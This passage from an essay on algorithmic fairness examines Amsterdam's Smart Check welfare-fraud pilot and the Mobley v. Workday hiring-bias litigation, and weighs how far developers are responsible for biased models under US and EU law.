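The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting could have overcorrected for nationality if live applicants differed less by nationality than the old records did. But the gap between the sexes also reversed, even though the city had not weighted anything by sex and men were still at a disadvantage on the earlier data after the reweighting. Something else must have contributed in the pilot, such as who applied, how staff judged the flagged applications, or chance.

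The gap between men and women could well be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women (about 22% more), the significance test used for adverse impact would give *z* = 1.4, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women instead, *z* would be 2.2. A gap of this size in a pilot of this size is therefore near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, and the city compared several pairs of groups, which made a chance gap more likely. Weerts found that data professionals in Dutch public bodies want guidance on this problem of small samples and many comparisons.

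Staff judgement affected the count of false positives, because a "false positive" was a flagged application that an employee decided did not deserve investigation. If employees gave foreign applicants less benefit of the doubt, they would confirm more of the flags on those applicants, and the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about foreigners. To distinguish this effect from a real change in the model's errors, several people would have to judge the same applications independently.

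The choice of fairness measure explains only part of what went wrong. It accounts for the wider gap in false discovery rates, and correcting for nationality alone may account for the worse results for parents. It doesn't explain why the gap on the chosen measure reopened, or why the model was no better than caseworkers at finding cases. On the evidence, differences between the records and live applicants caused the over-flagging, and the reversal could be due to those differences, to chance or to the people doing the checking.

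### The recipients' council and the decision to stop

Some of the people Smart Check would score wanted it scrapped rather than improved. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. The city dropped several features, including age, in response to the council's comments, but the council still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could answer that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. That is a fair response to the 3% figure, but it does not address the council's objection about rights.

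Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that reweighting by nationality might protect migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such effects would be hard to detect. He questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

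Elected politicians had little say in these questions. Members of the city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking. A Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie, has since complained more generally that governments often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

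After the pilot, the project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Better statistics would not have satisfied everyone, because people also disputed the project's aim. That dispute did not cause the statistical failures, but it left the team with little political support for another attempt.

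### Finding the cause before correcting the numbers

Weerts gives a general reason to be wary of corrections like Amsterdam's. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods that maximise accuracy subject to a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' error rates. Most place few restrictions on how the model meets the constraint. A model that wrongly flags 10% of one group and 20% of another can meet it by wrongly flagging 20% of both, which helps neither group. Weerts told the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality.

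She recommends looking for the cause first, because different causes need different remedies. If a model is inaccurate about a group because it has seen few examples, more examples may help. If the label is poor, the developer needs a better one. If the records over-represent certain people, reweighting can sometimes compensate, as long as the records cover everyone well enough. Usually, though, the organisation has to collect new data by selecting people at random. For Smart Check, that would have meant investigating applicants nobody suspected, and some of the professionals Weerts interviewed said inspectors see little point in such checks. If some groups make more mistakes because they don't know the rules, adjusting a model won't fix that, but a city can explain the rules to them.

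None of the 14 professionals used the standard debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to. They found it hardest to decide when a disparity was justified, and several thought that organisations left too much of that decision to developers. The sample is small and comes only from the Dutch public and semi-public sector, so it does not show that the methods never work. The adverse impact of some pymetrics models does not show this either, because it might have been worse without the company's constraint.

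Weerts also explains that Dutch and European law requires an objective justification for a neutral-looking procedure that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Part of that justification is evidence that the procedure works. Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding cases, so its disparities would have been hard to justify, whatever their cause.

### Failure or success?

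De Zwart thinks the project shows that responsible design failed. The city used an interpretable model, left out sensitive features, consulted experts and recipients, tested for bias and corrected it, and the model was still biased and ineffective. In his view, a better technique would not have helped, because the idea was wrong from the start.

One could also argue that the process worked. The city set criteria, ran a limited trial, found that the model did not meet them and abandoned it after a few months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Testing was valuable, but the pilot exposed real applicants to needless investigations, and the tests could reveal only the disparities the city looked for, which did not include those affecting parents. Amsterdam also stopped the harmful model without managing to correct it.

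Weerts is undecided about whether governments should give up on such systems. She has some sympathy with Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government has shown it cannot use them properly, but she thinks it should be possible to use them well in some cases, though this might be too expensive to be worthwhile.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is also uneasy about stopping the pilot because it meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

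## What developers answer for

Amsterdam both built and used Smart Check, so residents knew whom to hold responsible. Most models involve more people and organizations. A researcher publishes a method, a software company uses it to train a hiring model, an employer buys the model, and a recruiter reads the list of names it produces. If the model keeps rejecting people who took parental leave, each of them can blame somebody else.

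### Cause, blame, duty and liability

Suppose a company's model scores applicants by their years of continuous employment, and an employer uses it to reject a woman who has just returned from leave. "Is the company responsible?" could mean any of four things. The company's choice of feature is a *cause* of her rejection if she would have passed without it. The company is *blameworthy* if it could have chosen differently and knew, or should have known, what the feature would do. It has a *duty to prevent* such rejections if it can stop them and can reasonably be expected to, whoever was at fault before. It is *legally liable* if a court can make it pay compensation or change what it does.

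A developer can help cause harm without being to blame for it, and can be to blame without being legally liable. The developer of the care-management algorithm helped cause hospitals to overlook sick Black patients. It had used its industry's standard label, so it is reasonable to hesitate before blaming it for the years when nobody had checked. But once researchers showed it the results, it had a duty to act, and it would have been to blame if it had ignored them, whether or not a court could have held it liable. A manufacturer can also be liable without being to blame, because under *strict liability* it must pay for the harm a defective product does even if it took every reasonable care.

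A company that proves it meant no harm is less to blame, but its good intentions have little bearing on whether it should now fix the model.

### Control and foreseeability

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are to blame only for what they could control and foresee. Developers control a good deal, since somebody at the company decides which records to use, what to predict, how to count errors and whether to compare results between groups. If nobody thinks about these decisions, the software's default settings apply. Many programs, for example, turn a probability into a "yes" at 50%, regardless of how much harm each kind of mistake does. An engineer who believes that learning is neutral has no reason to question that setting, so she can't justify it as a colleague who chose 50% deliberately could.

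Developers can foresee more harms now because evidence has accumulated. When Amazon began its recruiting tool in 2014, an engineer might honestly have been surprised that a model trained mostly on men's résumés would mark down graduates of women's colleges. An engineer who repeats the experiment in 2026 can't use that excuse. She may still be unable to predict which group her model will disadvantage, or by how much. The bias in Amsterdam's model, for example, changed direction after the city corrected it. But a drug company can't predict which patients will react badly to a new drug either, so it runs trials. If a type of harm is well known and a test would reveal it, a developer who didn't know about it probably didn't test for it.

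The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine this reasoning. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and so can fairly answer for it. Nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its own rules through experience, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame its maker or operator. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

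The philosopher Rune Nyrup describes a real case of unpredictability. A system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more often photographed next to a ruler. The designers did not intend this, and an inspector who read a full account of their choices would probably have missed it.

Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that go on learning while people use them. It is much weaker for a loan model whose weights stay fixed after the bank installs it, because the developer can first test the model on thousands of invented applicants. Testing the lesion classifier on photographs without rulers would have exposed its mistake. Even if a system's behaviour is unpredictable, somebody who knows this decides to release it. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular surprising output, but developers can still have a duty to test the system, monitor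 it and withdraw it if necessary.

### "The data did it"

The best defence of this excuse is moral. The managers who gave returning parents poor reviews treated them unfairly, while the engineer who later trained a model on those reviews never met the parents. Critics who focus on the engineer may let the managers escape blame, and the managers are the ones who could stop the unfair reviews.

But more than one person can be at fault. If a baker sells bread made from flour he had good reason to think was contaminated, he and the miller are both to blame. It was also the engineer who turned the managers' opinions about their own staff into a rule for strangers. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) lists blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. Some legislators now reject that excuse. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*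 (Mills, 2026), since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

American federal law accepts part of the excuse, because it separates intentional discrimination from disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Under the precedent Lin applied, showing that a company was "merely aware" that a policy would harm a protected group does not prove intent. A developer that uses data it knows contain old discrimination may therefore not have discriminated intentionally, legally speaking. Lack of intent is unconvincing as a moral excuse here, since knowing about a harm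 is usually a reason for more blame.

Disparate impact is the part of the law that applies to such a developer, and the federal government has been abandoning it. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to make enforcing disparate impact law a low priority. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's interpretation went further. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and neither document repeals that statute. Applicants can still sue, and the department's opinions do not bind courts. But an applicant who sues needs the records that would reveal a disparity, and has lost the federal government's help in getting them. The excuse is no better reasoned than it was in 2024, but it is now more useful to an American developer.

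The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties concerning the data themselves. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. Doing so might have led the care-management developer to notice that bills are a poor measure of need. Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system keeps learning while in use, Article 15 requires them to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into it. A provider that blamed the data would come close to admitting that it had breached these duties.

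These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect. According to the trade body Leaseurope, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place first. This is reasonable for a requirement such as representative data, because companies need to know how regulators will measure it. It is less persuasive for the duty to state what a label measures, because a developer can do that without a technical standard.

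The amendments also make testing easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### "The customer decides"

Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications, told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight". This is a commercial version of the tool claim, and there is a good case for it. An employer knows what the job involves, chooses the qualifications and has the authority to hire. Workday has more than 11,500 customers and cannot supervise all their recruiters. If software companies had to answer for everything their customers did, it would be risky to sell even general-purpose software such as spreadsheets.

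Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that the laws he sued under did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in a 2024 order. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses a person or a program to do it.

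Lin also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others. The complaint quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers make all the decisions.

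At a hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The company's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew what the tool did. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is also a responsibility gap, but it comes from dividing work between two companies and would exist even if the program were perfectly predictable.

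The 2024 order held only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a case. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim collectively. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Workday called the claims false and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That reply doesn't settle the matter, because an unbroken work history can be both a qualification and a proxy.

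In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said there was no evidence that its AI features had scored most of the people who joined. It also said that each customer chooses whether to switch those features on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

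Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If a tool halved someone's chances from 8% to 4%, rejection would be the usual result with or without it. The low rate of offers also makes Mobley's hundred rejections weaker evidence. To tell whether the screening put a group at a disadvantage, someone would have to compare the rates at which different groups passed it, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not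 include age.

Whatever the court decides, the vendor and its customer each control part of the process. An employer can choose the requirements for a job and check who gets through, while the vendor knows how the scoring works and what other models it could have sold. Making vendors liable would not excuse employers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that employment lawyers believe employers must check tools for bias even when a third party supplies them.

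Customers also rely on what developers tell them. In *From Model Performance to Claim*, Kou (2024) considers machine learning scientists, who work even further from the people their methods affect. Kou distinguishes performance claims, such as "95% accurate", from *social claims*, such as "reduces moderators' workload". Either kind can be false while the other is true. In one of Kou's hypothetical cases, a second team gets only 85% accuracy from a misinformation detector but finds that it still saves moderators some work. Kou argues that because social claims persuade organisations to adopt a method, scientists should have to show that these claims hold up when others test them, and should answer for harm that results if they don't.

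This standard is fair because developers can avoid promising benefits without evidence even if they can't predict every use of a method. But it does not cover a developer who makes no promises, or a salesperson who exaggerates the claims of a careful paper. Those cases require a duty to warn customers about known problems as well as a duty not to mislead them.

### "We only maximised accuracy"

An engineer could defend this excuse by saying that she is good at prediction and her employer has lawyers and managers to consider everything else. A more accurate model also makes fewer mistakes about people. If every engineer adjusted models to suit her own conscience, customers would not know what they were buying.

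Developers often can't choose between models on accuracy alone. Suppose a company tests two hiring models on 10,000 past applicants. Model A classifies 8,420 of them correctly and model B 8,400. The models disagree on 1,000 applicants, and A is correct on 510 of those. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. But A recommends women at 70% of the rate for men, and B at 90%. An engineer who picks A for its accuracy is accepting a larger gap between men's and women's chances of an interview in exchange for an improvement that may be noise.

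The division of labour would be a good excuse if she had told her managers about both models and let them choose, but not if she reports only A's accuracy, because then nobody else knows there was a choice. Her silence also matters in an American court, where a dispute may depend on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have worked as well. Model B may be such a procedure, but the employer and the applicants probably don't know it exists.

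If A were clearly better, for example correct about 8,800 people, choosing B would mean accepting 400 more mistakes. That might still be justified, but an engineer should not make that choice for her employer without saying so. A record of the alternatives protects her here too, since it shows what the company gave up and who agreed to it.

### "No one person built it"

This is the problem of *many hands*, a term that Nissenbaum took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software errors, a lack of hardware safeguards, poor testing and overconfidence in the machine's reliability. Nissenbaum observed that the people closest to a harm often did not make the important decisions; the machine's operators, for example, had not written its software.

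The excuse is sometimes valid for individuals. Someone who cleaned the data for a hiring model may not have known what it would predict, and blaming her for the result would be unfair. A harm can also come from several decisions that were each reasonable, as when many employers independently buy the same screening tool, and looking for one guilty engineer would then be a mistake.

A company can gather information that no single employee has, assign someone to check the whole system, change its product and pay compensation. Nissenbaum warned that if people stop asking who is accountable because many people contributed to a system, nobody has an incentive to take care. She recommended clear professional standards of care, so that people can tell whether someone was negligent. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate victims, and proposed strict liability for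 software sold to consumers or capable of serious harm. Under strict liability, victims do not have to establish who was at fault. However, it gives companies a reason to avoid useful products that carry risk, and it works poorly when victims, such as rejected applicants, do not know that a model affected them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law places duties only on those who use a tool. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies there have had to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The vendor has no such duty, although it usually has the technical knowledge. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, so an employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters make the decisions. The law also does not require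 employers to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not count. Outsiders cannot tell which employers are violating it, a serious defect in a law meant to create accountability. Mills notes that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter little if nobody looks for violations. In December 2025, an audit by the state comptroller examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

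The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the providers of AI systems and for the organisations that use them. This makes it harder for either to blame the other, although nobody will know how well it works until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### The objection that developers have no mandate

Rejecting the four excuses seems to give developers a lot of power. Nobody elected them, and they are not typical of the people their models affect. A company that decides how a hiring model should balance accuracy against equal treatment makes that choice for thousands of employers. Critics of neutrality might therefore prefer an engineer who tries to keep her values out of the model.

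The objection that a developer has no mandate to build her values into a model would be decisive if she could build a neutral one instead. Sometimes she nearly can, as with a machine that reads postcodes. But in hiring or lending, she has no more mandate for the default settings than for settings she chose deliberately. The objection does show that developers should not settle contested questions secretly, or alone when someone with better authority could decide. They could instead disclose their values, give the decision to others or decline to build the model.

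### Disclosing the values

Disclosure lets people see what they are relying on and reject it if they disagree. Nyrup distinguishes three kinds. *Epistemic transparency* means explaining the evidence and uncertainties behind a result, so that others can make the value judgements themselves. *Retrospective value transparency* means saying which values influenced the design, and *prospective value transparency* means saying what effects the model is likely to have on things people care about. For each kind, developers must be able to put the information into words, make it available to the right people and ensure that those people can use it.

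Each kind has limits. Engineers make too many choices to explain them all, and few applicants could interpret a table of uncertainties. An account of the designers' values works well when the choice is easy to see. If a company measures a "good employee" by sales figures, for example, its reasons and the alternatives are fairly easy to state. But such an account would not have revealed the ruler problem, because the designers had no opinion about rulers. A forecast of effects would be more useful to the people affected, but the developer has to predict them first. Nyrup concludes that the three kinds complement one another and that none is sufficient.

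Developers would have to record what the label measures, which alternatives they rejected and how they weighed different errors. They would then have to test the model's effects separately for each group and each job, and repeat the tests after customers began using it. They should report the results in terms outsiders can judge, such as "of every 100 capable applicants who have taken a career break, the tool rejects 30".

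The AI Act will require some of this, since the technical documentation for a high-risk system must explain what the system is designed to optimise and what trade-offs its developers made. Regulators will see that documentation, but applicants generally will not. Seeing it would help an applicant object, but it would not oblige anyone to consider her objection, and she might have no alternative if most employers in her field used the same tool.

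### Letting others decide

Giving the decision to affected people or elected bodies addresses the question of mandate more directly. The developer then has to consult them before fixing the design, show them real alternatives and accept their answer. Amsterdam met only part of this standard, since it consulted benefit recipients but went ahead with the pilot over their objections.

A commercial vendor has a harder task than a city. Workday's customers are in many places with different laws, and no single assembly represents everyone who applies to them for jobs. People also disagree about priorities, and *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* quotes the philosophers Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt, who think it unreasonable to expect public deliberation to produce one set that everybody supports equally. A majority might also be content with a system that treats a minority badly, so a vote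 cannot replace protection for individual rights.

Elected governments can set common minimum standards, but these may arrive late or change. Since 2025 the EU has postponed its rules and the US government has retreated from disparate impact as a legal standard. A developer that relied entirely on the law would have had to change its view of what it owed applicants each time, even though its models still affected them in the same way. Developers would do better to treat the law as a minimum, let customers and affected groups choose among lawful options, and keep testing for disparities even when no regulator asks.

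### Declining to build

Sometimes a developer should not build the model. This is clearest when the available labels can't measure what matters, or when the people affected have good reasons to reject the model's purpose. A team needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop, and someone with authority has to be willing to write off the money already spent, as Amsterdam eventually did.

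The usual reply is that a less careful competitor will build the model anyway. That may be true, and it weakens the claim that refusing prevents harm, but it does not show that taking part is acceptable. An accountant can't justify falsifying a company's books by pointing out that another accountant would do it. A better reply is that human decisions may be worse than the model's. Before refusing, a developer should compare the model with what would be used instead, including an improved human process. An individual engineer has fewer options than her company, but she can record her objection, tell the customer what she is allowed to disclose, or refuse the work. How much she is obliged to do depends partly on what she would lose by doing it.

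### Separating legitimate from illegitimate influences

Developers who accept that their work involves values still need to know which values may influence it, and how. For example, a vendor might stop using years of unbroken employment as a feature to avoid penalising parents, and its model might become slightly less accurate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* groups proposals for deciding whether such influences are acceptable into five strategies.

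| Strategy | What makes an influence legitimate | Applied to the vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | The value itself is a good one | Acceptable if fairness to parents is a value developers should promote |
| Consequentialist | Its results are good, often judged by performance | Unacceptable if any loss of accuracy counts against it, but acceptable if benefits to parents count too |
| Functionalist | It plays a permitted role in reasoning | The vendor may demand strong evidence before penalising a gap, but may not alter test results to hide the loss of accuracy |
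| Coordinative | It meets the expectations of people who rely on the work | Acceptable if it follows a known standard or customers expect it |
| Systemic | The wider institution meets certain conditions | Depends on whether outsiders can criticise and change how such tools are made |

The functionalist strategy, which draws on Heather Douglas, gives engineers the clearest day-to-day guidance. People who disagree about parental leave can still agree that nobody should falsify a test. But the strategy would also allow a vendor to demand very strong evidence before trusting parents, so it cannot show whose interests should count. The coordinative strategy protects customers from surprises, but their expectations may be unfair.

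*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes that any acceptable strategy must at least produce models that suit their context. It adapts Wendy Parker's view that a scientific model should be adequate for a purpose. Adequacy depends on the model's users, their methods and the background circumstances, as well as on how well the model represents the world. By this test, performance alone is not enough to judge a model, because an accurate tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another where doctors trust it too much. The vendor would have to say what its model is for, who will use it and what would count as failure.

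This discipline is useful, but it depends on the purpose being acceptable. A cost model may suit an insurer's purpose perfectly and still fail sick patients. The proposal allows people to reject a purpose outright, but its test of fit doesn't help them decide when to do so. That decision requires a separate moral argument about what the insurer owes its patients, and a developer who accepts the contract has taken a side in that argument.
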